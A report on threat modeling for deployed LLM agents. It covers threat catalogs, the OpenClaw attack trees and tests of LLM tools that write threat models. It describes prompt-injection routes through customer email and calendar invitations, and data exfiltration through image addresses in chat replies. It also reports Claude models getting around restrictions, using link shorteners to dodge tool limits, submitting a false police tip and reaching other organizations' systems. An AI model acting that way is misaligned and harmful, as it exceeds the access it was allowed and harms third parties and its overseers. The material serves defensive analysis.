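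Greater agreement can also have a drawback. Suppose Team A and Team B at the imaginary 40-person company had a catalog of only the eight threats on the traditional auditor's list, and both teams found all eight and nothing else.

| | Without a catalog | With the eight-threat catalog |
|---|---|---|
| Each team's recall, out of 12 threats | 50% | 67% |
| Agreement between the teams | 6% | 100% |
| Threats found by at least one team | 11 | 8 |

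Each team has improved, and a manager comparing the two documents would find that they agree. But the company now knows about fewer threats than before. Because of the catalog, both teams miss hidden instructions in mail and calendar invitations, false facts in the agent's memory, and requests that the agent misreads.

A team can add its own threats to a catalog, but people tend to underestimate what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012) asked people to estimate how often various problems would stop a car from starting. The problems were shown on a branching diagram that included a branch for "other problems". Some participants saw a version without three of the major branches, so they should have assigned all of those cases to "other problems". Even experienced mechanics increased that category by only about half as much as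 they should have.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who know more about a subject are less prone to this error but don't fully correct for it. The comparison is loose because estimating proportions is a different task from listing threats, but it suggests that a team shouldn't treat a catalog as complete just because nothing seems to be missing.

### An invitation that no employee opens

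The general catalog dates from 2005 and the air traffic one from 2009, so both are older than LLM agents, as is the Microsoft book behind the newspaper students' threat trees. Both catalogs include social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a person into giving up information or access. The office manager at the 40-person company would immediately recognize that threat as, say, a caller who pretends to be a supplier, and the company might train its staff to check who is calling.

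Suppose an outsider sends a calendar invitation whose description contains an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address. The agent reads it while looking for a free hour and may obey the instruction, even though no employee has opened the invitation. The attack resembles social engineering, but training the staff would not stop it because it deceives no person.

Someone who understands LLMs could interpret the old entry as covering the agent too, but the office manager would have no reason to, and would probably consider the entry dealt with after arranging the training. Teams C and D both overlooked calendar invitations when they worked without a catalog, and this catalog would not have prompted them to consider invitations.

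Catalogs made for agents already exist, though their coverage is uneven. Automated tools that apply fixed rules don't fill those gaps, because they find only what their rules describe. One such tool missed every AI flaw in a test. Even a current catalog has to be general enough for many companies, so it might warn that an agent can confuse two customers, but only the staff know that two of their customers are named Miller.

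One easy precaution would be to open the catalog last, as the senior experts did. The staff would first write down what could go wrong in their own work, such as sending one customer another customer's prices, and then use the catalog to look for threats they hadn't considered. That should at least keep the catalog from narrowing their first ideas, but these experiments did not test whether it works for non-specialists.

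## Threat modeling a deployed agent: the OpenClaw study

Even with a current catalog of agent threats, a company must work out which entries apply to its own agent and how much harm each could do. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this and applies it to OpenClaw, open-source software for running a personal AI agent. The analyst describes the system, rates the possible harm, draws attack trees (diagrams that break an attacker's goal down into the steps that could achieve it) and scores the risks.

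The researchers invented the deployment but based it on OpenClaw's documented features and default settings. They did the analysis themselves and scored it by judgment rather than by attacking a running agent. The study is therefore most useful for seeing what an analyst has to know at each step.

### One developer and one shared database

The invented user is a developer who runs a small online booking platform alone and has installed the agent on a workstation. The developer instructs the agent through Telegram, a messaging app, and the agent also reads and answers customers' support email. It can run commands, browse the web, edit files, send messages and store long-term memories. It has full access to the live database that the website, payments and reports all use, and its working folder contains a file with the database login. OpenClaw can run some of the agent's tools in a sandbox,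 an isolated area of the computer, but this is off by default.

The researchers use a data flow diagram to identify seven assets: the agent's access keys, the messaging accounts, the working files, the agent's memory, the agent software, the database and the platform's customers. Customers are on the list because the agent writes to them in the developer's name, so an attacker who controlled the agent could trick them into revealing their passwords.

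This step requires knowledge of the agent's configuration. An IT generalist could probably list the tools and logins, but would have more trouble discovering that the sandbox covers only the command and file tools, while the messaging and browsing tools run outside it. A company that rents an agent from a vendor may have no way to find out where each tool runs.

### What the business could lose

Next, someone who knows the business rates the harm from losing each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. "Low" means a quick recovery, and "high" means a slow one or none. The researchers considered four sources of harm: a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider and an accident. They identified nine harmful scenarios and rated all of them high except false information in the agent's memory, which they rated moderate. With so many high ratings, the priorities depend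 almost entirely on likelihood.

Non-specialists who know the business are well equipped for this step and might even improve on the published ratings. The agent in Van hamme and colleagues' study answers customers' email and can read everyone's records, so it could easily send one customer another's details, as in the case of the two Millers. Yet the study treats accidental disclosure of database records as not applicable, so a team that copied its ratings would miss this risk.

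### The attack tree for stolen customer records

In the scenario the researchers analyze most closely, a malicious customer sends a support email with an attachment containing hidden instructions for the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. The attack succeeds only if the agent obeys and the data leaves the system.

Each of these two objectives can have several routes. The method takes the likeliest route for each objective, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. It then takes the lower of the two results, because both objectives have to succeed:

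likelihood = lower of (easiest way to control the agent, easiest way to get the data out)

risk = likelihood × impact, where low = 1, moderate = 2 and high = 3

| | Default settings | Sandbox without network access | Sandbox plus email and link controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the agent through a customer's email | High | High | High |
| Get data out with an upload command | High | Low | Low |
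| Get data out in an email from the agent | High | High | Low |
| Get data out through an image in the agent's Telegram reply | High | High | Low |
| Get data out through a link in that reply | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Overall likelihood | High | High | Low |
| Impact | High | High | High |
| Risk | 9 (very high) | 9 (very high) | 3 (moderate) |

In the image route, the agent writes the stolen records into the web address of an image on the attacker's server. Telegram fetches images automatically, so the attacker receives the data as soon as the reply appears. The link route is less likely to work because the developer has to click the link.

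Cutting off the sandbox's network access stops the upload command but leaves the risk at 9, because the agent sends email and Telegram replies from outside the sandbox. The researchers then restrict whom the agent may email and filter suspicious web addresses out of its replies. With both controls the risk drops to 3, but with only one of them it would still be 9.

A single gap in the analyst's knowledge can therefore make the score badly wrong. A team that didn't know about the image trick might use the sandbox, restrict the agent's email and record a risk of 3 when the risk was still 9. Office staff are unlikely to know such tricks, which come from attack research. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogs consulted. They point out that the tree shows where a newly discovered technique belongs. That makes updating easier,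 but a team can't tell from the tree that a branch is missing.

The final score of 3 may be too low even for the published tree. The attacker is a customer, and the agent's job includes answering customers, so a list of permitted recipients might well include the attacker's address. The agent's browser also runs outside the sandbox and could presumably leak data by opening a web address that contains it. The researchers don't discuss either possibility for this scenario, and either one could raise the risk back to 9. Limiting the agent to the record of the customer it is helping, as suggested for the 40-person company, would be a stronger fix.

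### One judgment about the attacker's skill

The likelihood rating for each route starts with how likely the attack is to succeed against the existing controls, then is adjusted for how well the attacker's ability matches the skill required. A high match raises the rating one level unless it is already high, a low match lowers it one level unless it is already low, and a moderate match leaves it unchanged.

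The malicious customer has little technical ability. The published scores make sense if getting the data out takes moderate skill, which makes the match between the customer's ability and the skill required moderate. But the researchers also describe the attack as needing no technical sophistication beyond a convincing message. If that means low skill, the match is high, the likelihood with every control in place rises from low to moderate, and the risk rises from 3 to 6 (high). Two teams could draw the same tree and choose the same controls but report different risks because they rated the match one level apart.

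The researchers chose coarse levels to limit this kind of subjectivity, and they record every rating so a reviewer can challenge it. But with only three levels, a one-level disagreement can double the score. Non-specialists would probably disagree often, since the untrained students who rated software flaws misjudged attack complexity almost half the time.

The method also doesn't account for the number of routes. Suppose an attacker has three independent routes, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, but the score is the same as for a single route. Van hamme and colleagues recognize this and recommend also looking at the full set of routes.

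### Harm without an attacker

In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent's database command leaves out the "unpaid" condition, so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed purchases, and the revenue reports are wrong.

This tree also has two parts. The model has to make a mistake, which the researchers consider moderately likely, and the mistake has to take effect, which is highly likely because the agent can change any record. The lower likelihood is moderate, so the risk is 2 × 3, or 6. A read-only database login reduces the second likelihood to low and the risk to 3.

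However, a read-only login would also stop the agent from canceling the bookings the developer wanted canceled. The researchers also mention having a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent. They don't score this option, and it works only if that person notices the missing word.

The score of 6 also depends on the method's convention of giving each scenario the highest rating from any source. The researchers rated the impact of accidental damage to the database as moderate and that of deliberate damage as high. With the moderate rating, the risk would be 4.

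A non-specialist team could contribute a lot here. Someone who handles refunds would quickly see what could go wrong with a mass cancellation, without knowing anything about attacks. The team would still have to find out whether the agent can change records or only read them.

The sandbox doesn't help with this scenario or with a third, in which hidden text on a web page makes the agent run a query so large that the booking platform stops working. Limits on queries reduce that risk from 9 to 3. Van hamme and colleagues conclude that restricting what an agent can do works better than filtering what it reads. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, reaches a similar conclusion after analyzing eleven attacks on agents, and recommends treating the model as an untrusted component. This is fairly good news for non-specialists, who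 can list what an agent can do more easily than they can list every way to trick it.

### Aids for listing agent threats

Van hamme and colleagues consulted several public catalogs to draw their trees. OWASP's guide to agent threats covers agent design, memory, planning and autonomy, tool use, and deployment and operations. More than 100 industry experts helped develop OWASP's top-ten list for agents. ATLAS, from the US nonprofit MITRE, is a regularly updated collection of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. These catalogs supply the attack research that a non-specialist team lacks.

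*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "AI agent-specific attacks", which includes prompt injection, corrupted context, subverted reasoning and unsafe use of tools. A team using the categories by hand would get one new heading for most of the threats specific to agents. The paper also describes software that produces a threat model automatically from a system diagram. The developers trained the software's models on about 1,200 synthetic examples and evaluated the models rather than people using the tool. Two of the developers work at Effectz.AI, a software company, and another at Accenture, a consulting firm.

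*PHANTOM-B* (Shostack, 2026) is the aid most clearly designed for people who aren't AI security experts. It presents eight threats as prompts for engineering teams that use someone else's model. The questions below apply these threats to the 40-person company.

| Threat | A question for the 40-person company |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Who outside the company can put text where the agent will read it? |
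| Hallucination | What happens if the agent invents a price? |
| Anthropomorphization | Are we counting on the agent to obey "don't" as a conscientious employee would? |
| Non-explainability | Could we explain to a customer why the agent did something? |
| Training issues | Could bad training data affect its answers? |
| Over-reliance | Which emails go out without anyone checking them? |
| Missing security engineering | Does the agent's database login allow more than the job requires? |
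| Biases | Does the agent treat some customers worse than others? |

With these questions, the staff would probably find several threats that are hard to see with STRIDE, such as hidden instructions in mail and calendar invitations. The question about unchecked emails might lead them to the two Millers. No question specifically addresses false facts in the agent's memory, since "training issues" concerns the data used to build the model. "Missing security engineering" covers everything that ordinary security work should catch, so a team without a security background would need another aid for that category.

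*Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2026) reports that long catalogs led clients' teams to waste time rediscovering threats that STRIDE already covers. The newspaper students seem to have had similar trouble, giving up partway through a long list. A list of eight is easier to finish, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether it leads to better threat models.

In *Why PHANTOM-B?*, Shostack claims that a team can apply PHANTOM-B in under an hour and that large cloud companies and banks helped validate it, but he gives no data. He also made the ratings in the white paper's comparison table, which list PHANTOM-B as easier to learn and use than ATLAS. PHANTOM-B is free, but Shostack's firm sells threat modeling training, which the PHANTOM-B announcement advertises, and a partner company sells PHANTOM-B wallet cards.

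There seems to be no published test of any of these four aids with non-specialist teams.

### What public tests of attacks leave out

A team might also estimate likelihood from benchmarks, which are standard sets of attacks for testing AI systems. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks checked how much the main benchmarks cover. They used an LLM to extract attacks from 932 research papers, then sorted the attacks into a grid by four possible goals and six kinds of defense that an attack can get around.

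Three leading benchmarks together cover at most six of the grid's 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, all about making a model produce harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test agents with planted instructions, and both cover the same two cells. So a vendor could truthfully report excellent HarmBench results for an agent that nobody had tested against hidden instructions in email. Those six cells contain about 80% of the attack types in the researchers' catalog, so the benchmarks do cover the most-studied attacks. But none of the six benchmarks examined, including three smaller ones, tests attacks that disrupt a service, such as overloading the booking database, a threat that Van hamme and colleagues gave the highest possible risk score.

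The catalog also includes instructions hidden in calendar invitations, the threat that Teams C and D overlooked. Iyer and colleagues added it themselves because their search found it in none of the 932 papers. In a sample they checked, the search had missed about one attack in ten, so a paper may have mentioned it. Still, researchers seem to have largely overlooked this threat, just as an office manager might.

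Experts also classify and name the same threats differently. The catalog lists no attack types in the cell for stealing information through planted instructions, although two of the benchmarks test such attacks and the OpenClaw tree uses one as its scenario. The researchers seem to have classified these attacks as hijacking an agent's tools. One well-known attack appears under 29 different names. When two people classified the same 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86% of the time. Teams that write their own lists from scratch would probably look less consistent, even when they had the same threats in mind.

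*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies of agent security and found a related imbalance in the 22 attack studies it examined in detail. Most tested attacks on single agents through prompts, memory or tools. Fewer dealt with interactions between people and agents or with harm that builds up over a long time. A company whose staff work with an agent every day therefore has little research to draw on for some of the problems it is more likely to face.

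### Surprises at Anthropic

Specialist organizations also fail to anticipate what agents do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended behavior by the company's Claude models:

- exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
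- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a case in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a police form for tips about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up tip. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms. Like an incomplete threat catalog, the instructions didn't cover every harmful action. A technical block on sending anything to live websites would have prevented the false tip even if nobody had thought of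 police forms.

A false assumption about internet access caused a more serious set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents.

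These reports suggest a weakness in the read-only login proposed for the booking database. The agent's working folder contains a login with full rights. If the developer leaves it there after adding the read-only login, an agent that works around restrictions could use it. The reports can't be used to measure recall, because they don't include how many threats Anthropic's specialists had listed beforehand.

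### No measure of agreement between teams

No published study appears to have had several teams threat-model the same agent deployment, so it is unknown how much such teams agree. The precision and recall of non-specialists in threat-modeling agents are also unknown.

In most published threat models of agents, a single group of specialists analyzes a single system. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) applies a layered framework called MAESTRO to an agent that monitors a computer network. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues examine a research assistant made by NVIDIA, where several of them work. They released records of more than 10,000 test runs, far more evidence about an agent's behavior than the OpenClaw study has. But they still see too little evidence on how to make agents safe in practice, especially in large companies.

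*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields. Participants judged what the field should work on, and ranked a risk management framework for agents fourth among the most cost-effective priorities and tenth among the most important. They did not describe how they had threat-modeled a particular agent, so the interviews don't supply the missing evidence either. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell AI security testing or agent-monitoring tools, and they disclose that the recommendations could benefit those companies.

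Experience using agents may not help people recognize threats. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), 303 people used agents that deceived them, and only 2.7% correctly identified the deception. Experts in the task's subject were more susceptible than other participants. Noticing deception during a task differs from listing threats beforehand, so this is only indirect evidence about threat modeling.

The OpenClaw deployment would be a good basis for a direct test because its description, harm ratings and attack trees are already public. Researchers could give several office teams the same description and compare their trees branch by branch. They would first have to correct the reference list, for example by adding accidental disclosure of one customer's records to another.

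## AI tools that write threat models on their own

Large language models are trained on far more attack research than a non-specialist will ever read, and they can write a threat model in minutes. A company could describe its agent to one and ask for a list of threats. Researchers have tested tools that do this, but their results range from poor to excellent, largely because the researchers score the tools differently.

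There is still little research on AI tools that write threat models. *LLMs in DevSecOps* (2026), a November review of research on LLMs in secure software development, covers 21 main studies. Only three deal with threat modeling and security planning, and those focus on a few kinds of system.

### Comparing the tools with people

*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) tested six LLM tools on two applications that use biometric authentication, which recognizes people by physical features such as their faces. The tools produced 56 threat models, which the researchers compared with four baselines representing the work of novice and expert analysts. One of the researchers, Van Landuyt, had also worked on the study of 96 threat models.

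To compare so many lists, the researchers used sentence transformers, which are models that turn a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. Software can then compare two threats, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom corrects for the size of the numbers, so two texts with the same meaning should score close to 1. A threat listed by a tool usually counts as a match for one listed by a person if their similarity exceeds a chosen cutoff.

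The tools produced threats somewhat similar to the human ones, but performed poorly overall and were particularly weak on expert-level threats. A non-specialist team would most want help with those threats, since it is least likely to think of them itself.

Differences between the tools depended about as much on how they prompted the LLM as on how well it could reason, so a company that switches to a better model may still get poor results from a badly designed tool. The tools used models from 2025 or earlier, so their low scores are not evidence about what current models can do. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* calls one published threat model from Claude bad, but one expert opinion about one document doesn't settle the question either.

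### Comparing the tools with known flaws

Human baselines can contain mistakes and omissions. To avoid these errors, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) used two applications whose developers had deliberately made them insecure for training and testing, as described in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. AzureGoat is a cloud application with seven known flaws. VulnBank is an imitation bank with 63, including ten in its AI customer support.

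The researchers compared two tools. Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool applies fixed rules based on STRIDE to a diagram. ThreMoLIA, which the researchers developed, gives an LLM, in this case GPT-5, the system's diagrams and documents along with material from threat catalogs, including several for AI. Neither tool received the list of flaws. An expert then counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

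| Application | Tool and input | Flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, data flow diagram only | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some project documentation added | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation added | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the last two results combined | 58 of 63 |
| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

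Across both applications, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of 70 flaws (93%) and Microsoft's tool covered 39 (56%). ThreMoLIA's total uses its combined result for VulnBank, and with its best single configuration there, the total would be 61 (87%).

ThreMoLIA's best configurations covered all ten AI flaws and Microsoft's tool covered none, but this explains only part of the gap between them. On VulnBank's other 53 flaws, ThreMoLIA's combined result covered 48 (91%) and Microsoft's tool covered 35 (66%). Microsoft's rule-based tool did well on conventional problems and covered every flaw in session management, which keeps track of who is logged in.

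The researchers did not count false positives. They argue that a threat can be valid even if the application has no matching flaw, because there is no limit to the number of valid threats. That is reasonable in principle, but without a penalty for false positives, a longer list could raise a tool's score but never lower it. ThreMoLIA uses an LLM to remove invented threats, but the coverage figures don't show how well this works or how many irrelevant threats remain.

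GPT-5's training data may also have included descriptions of both applications. Adamov and colleagues renamed the applications to make them harder to recognize, but a model might still recognize their designs.

### Why the results differ so much

| | Biometric benchmark | Vulnerable applications |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Threats from novices and experts | 70 known flaws |
| LLM tools | Six | One, built by the researchers |
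| Models | From 2025 or earlier | GPT-5 |
| Who or what decided on matches | Sentence transformers | A human expert |
| Result | Low, especially on expert-level threats | 93% coverage |

Matching the different reference lists takes different kinds of knowledge. Applications built for teaching contain well-known types of flaw, such as AzureGoat's cross-site scripting, which an LLM's training data describes many times. An expert's list may include threats that depend on details of one system's design. *GARAGE* (2026) found a similar contrast in 320 experiments on four real attacks on cars. The researchers withheld everything the tool's knowledge base held directly about an attack, then had eight LLMs try to reconstruct it. The proprietary models averaged 59 out of 100. They were good at general attack patterns but poor at technical detail, and their coverage of how an attacker would get malicious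 code to run was only 15%.

The models also differ, and GPT-5 may be better than some or all of those in the biometric benchmark. Nobody can tell how much of the gap this explains, because the systems and the scoring differ as well.

The scoring rule alone can make the same work look excellent or poor. Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025), in *ACSE-Eval*, had security engineers write threat models for 100 systems built on Amazon's cloud platform. The researchers then tested six LLMs, released between August 2024 and May 2025, three times on each task. They measured how much of the experts' threat models each LLM matched under several classification schemes. The best results for GPT-4.1 came from giving it the system's code, its architecture diagram in code form and three worked examples:

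| What the LLM had to match | Coverage |
|---|---|
| STRIDE category | 99% |
| Category in OWASP's top ten for web applications | 90% |
| Affected cloud service | 56% |
| Attack technique in MITRE's ATT&CK catalog | 50% |
| Type of weakness in the CWE catalog | 39% |

STRIDE has only six categories, so an LLM could probably score close to 100% by mentioning all of them. The 39% score for CWE codes may be too low, because an LLM can describe a threat correctly but give it a different code from the one the experts chose. A vendor could truthfully advertise 99% coverage based on STRIDE, even though the same model scored 39% on the same task when measured by CWE codes.

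### Similar wording, different threats

Grofsky (2025) developed AegisShield as a doctoral project for small organizations without security expertise. He compared more than 8,000 threats from the tool with 243 that experts had written in 15 case studies. He reports that AegisShield's threats were easier to read than the experts' and similar in meaning, and that the tool linked 85.4% of threats to ATT&CK techniques.

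These results are encouraging for readability, but none of them measures what share of the 243 expert threats the tool found. Suppose a tool writes ten threats for the imaginary 40-person company, all variations on someone posing as an employee. All ten resemble an expert's threat, because posing as an employee is on the consultant's list, but the tool has found only one of the twelve threats on that list, a recall of 8%.

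Checking whether each expert threat has a match in the tool's output would be closer to measuring recall, but a tool that generates enough text will get some matches by chance. AegisShield produced an average of more than 500 threats per case study. If each unrelated threat independently had a 1% chance of exceeding the similarity cutoff, the chance of a given expert threat getting at least one accidental match among 500 would be 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99%.

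Two descriptions can also be nearly identical and still refer to different threats. Consider these three:

- A: "An email makes the agent send out the customer list."
- B: "An invitation makes the agent send out the customer list."
- C: "Hidden text in mail leads to theft of client records."

The simplest way to turn a sentence into numbers is to count how often each word occurs. With word counts, A and B have a similarity of 11/12, or 0.92, because they differ in only one word. A and C share no words, so their similarity is 0. But A and C describe the same attack, while B describes the calendar route, which a mail filter wouldn't block. Sentence transformers are much better than word counts at recognizing that "client" and "customer" are related, but they may still rate A and B as nearly identical because the two sentences share almost all their words. A tool that found only the email attack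 could then get credit for the calendar attack as well.

ACSE-Eval shows that a language model can score higher on similarity but lower on coverage. Given code, a diagram and worked examples, GPT-4o wrote threat models with a similarity of 0.81 to the experts', compared with 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Gemini covered 47% of the ATT&CK techniques and GPT-4o covered 27%, and Gemini also scored higher on STRIDE, OWASP and CWE. The worked examples may have taught GPT-4o to imitate the experts' format and style more than their analysis.

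Choosing ATT&CK techniques by similarity has also worked poorly. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed at Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code and draws attack trees. The tool labels each step in a tree with the ATT&CK technique whose description is most similar. It found a label for virtually every step, but a panel of LLM judges accepted only 29% of the 1,683 labels. For example, the tool labeled an insider's existing access to a database as "Serverless Execution", although that technique is an attacker's action, not a permission. AegisShield's 85.4% therefore calls for caution, because a tool can link a threat to a technique without choosing the right one.

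### One run or several

An LLM can give different answers to the same question, so a team could get two different threat models by running the same tool twice. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), which tested models on finding flaws in code, no model gave consistent results across three identical attempts. Gemini, the most consistent, came close, but Claude's detection rate was 15% higher.

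Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) studied a simpler task in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*. They gave eight small open models six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which STRIDE categories applied. When the settings allowed random variation, they ran each threat ten times and accepted a category if it appeared in at least five runs. A company that ran the model only once could therefore have a 50% chance of missing a category that the study accepted.

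Some outputs were empty or contradictory, or contained categories that don't exist in STRIDE. Larger models generally did better, but not reliably, and models with extra training on security or telecommunications did not consistently beat general ones. The models tested were much smaller than those behind most commercial tools, so the failure rates probably don't apply to those tools. The finding about specialized models is still a reason not to pay extra for a "security LLM" without testing it.

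Running a tool several times helps catch threats that appear in only some of its outputs. If each run has a 50% chance of including a threat, three independent runs have an 87.5% chance of including it at least once. But repetition doesn't help with threats that never appear, and each run may add more irrelevant threats for someone to sort through.

ThreMoLIA's two configurations with added documentation covered 54 and 52 of the 63 flaws in VulnBank. Together they covered 58. Both found 48 of these, and only one found each of the other ten. Both missed the remaining five flaws. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared only one or two (63 × 9/63 × 11/63 is about 1.6). Some of the five may have been impossible to see in the diagrams and documents, however many times the tool analyzed them.

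The two configurations differed in their documentation, so comparing their results doesn't measure random variation alone. Adamov and colleagues ran each configuration three times and combined the results before scoring, which makes the tool look more stable than it might to a company that runs it once. The configuration with the most documentation covered two fewer flaws than the one with less, so more documentation didn't always help.

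Using different models is another way to get variety. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) compared leading models on flaws from deployed software. Some were better at working out how an oddity in the code could become an attack, and others at searching broadly. The study tested code review, but threat modeling also needs both abilities. Bissoli, Mollaeefar and Ranise (2026), in *Benchmarking the effectiveness of multi-agent LLMs in collaborative privacy threat modeling*, found that several LLM agents imitating a group discussion could identify privacy threats more accurately and completely than one. Models running on an organization's own computers did about as well as cloud models, which matters to a company that doesn't want to send a vendor a description of its weaknesses.

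### Threats that would fit any system

A rule-based tool might report only that "User can be spoofed". In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues contrast this with an LLM's warning that an attacker could get past facial recognition with a high-quality photograph or video of the user. Someone with no security training can understand that warning and check whether the system is vulnerable to the attack.

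Threat models written by LLMs sometimes include generic threats or items that aren't threats. ChatGPT listed the threat that attackers might repeatedly try different face data, with the usual advice to limit attempts. The researchers classify this as mindless repetition of common security knowledge. STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool, listed an instruction to log all authentication attempts as a threat, but logging is a defense.

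Verreydt and colleagues suggest that a useful threat description is actionable, motivated and tailored to the system. It identifies the design flaw and a fix, explains why the threat matters, and refers to the actual system. Here is how two threats for the 40-person company might compare:

| | Generic | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An attacker gains unauthorized access to sensitive data | A stranger's email instructs the agent to look up customers and mail their details out |
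| Why it matters | Data breaches are harmful | The agent reads every customer record and can email anyone |
| What to do | Use strong access controls | Block the customer database while the agent handles outside mail |

A lenient scorer could count both versions as covering the same threat, but only the useful one would help the office manager decide what to change. Precision and recall don't measure this difference.

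To write a useful threat model, a tool needs details such as what the agent can read and whom it can email. ThreatForest gets these details from source code. At a company without the source code for its vendor's agent, the staff would have to describe the deployment themselves. If they didn't mention that the agent reads calendar invitations, the tool might not cover them in the threat model.

Of the systems in these tests, VulnBank's AI customer support comes closest to being an agent with a published list of flaws. The results suggest that an LLM tool with current catalogs is a better choice for modeling threats to agents than rules written for ordinary software. They don't show how completely the tool would cover the threats to an agent that reads mail, remembers facts and acts for its users.

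### When an LLM marks an LLM's work

Human experts are expensive, so researchers increasingly use LLMs to grade AI-written threat models. Leo and colleagues did this for ThreatForest, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested it on seven applications, including a chatbot, a health care system and a car factory system. Three LLM judges with different instructions rated each result. A fourth reviewed the ratings and could only lower them, and only if it found a specific defect.

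On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is "acceptable" and 0.75 is "good", the threats averaged 0.63, the attack trees 0.64 and the proposed fixes 0.68. The judges often objected that a threat was overstated or referred to parts that weren't in the application's description.

ThreatForest uses ten stages of LLM agents, and the researchers also tried giving the whole task to the same model in one request.

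| | ThreatForest | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Rating of attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Rating of fixes | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| ATT&CK labels accepted | 29% | 63% |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Average cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The single request did better on most ratings, but ThreatForest produced almost three times as many attack steps. Someone would have to read all 240, so the extra steps help only if they reveal something new. Both approaches took less than ten minutes on average, far less than the 69 hours of expert time in Toreon's projects.

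The ratings are more useful for comparing these two approaches than for judging whether either is complete. No human expert had written a reference list, so the researchers couldn't calculate recall. The judges did rate completeness, but a judge has to think of a threat to notice that it is missing. ThreatForest wrote exactly 12 threats for each of the seven applications. A chatbot and a car factory are unlikely to have the same number of important threats, so that number probably reflects the tool's design.

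A judge may also share the generator's blind spots. The judges ran on a model from the same family as the one they graded, and Leo and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the 63% for the single request's labels. The judges also worked from the same description of the application as the tool. If ThreatForest overlooked a component when it read the code, the description would omit it and the judges would have no indication that it was missing.

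As a check, the researchers had an LLM from a different family grade a sample of 56 items without seeing the original ratings. Its quality ratings were within one level of the panel's 98% of the time, and tended to be higher where they differed. This is good evidence that the panel wasn't unusually lenient, but weaker evidence that it noticed what was missing, because LLMs from different companies may have learned from many of the same texts. The researchers acknowledge that this check could miss blind spots common to both families. They plan for human experts to review the ratings, but the published scores do not depend on that review.

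A company could check its own tool by comparing the output with threat models it already trusts, but Shostack + Friends point out that many organizations don't have a good collection of them. An easier test is to use known flaws. The 40-person company could describe an invented deployment in which the agent has a payment tool with no spending limit and reads a shared folder that outsiders can write to. It could then run the threat-modeling tool several times and count how often the output mentions each problem. If the company also uses an LLM as a judge, it could delete one of those threats from a finished list and check whether the judge flags the omission.

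## Non-specialists working with AI suggestions

A company's staff can also use an AI-written threat model as a draft to correct. They would remove threats that don't apply and add ones the LLM couldn't identify from the information it had, such as the risk of confusing the two Millers. This could combine the information about attacks in the LLM's training data with the staff's knowledge of the business, as long as the staff don't trust the draft too much.

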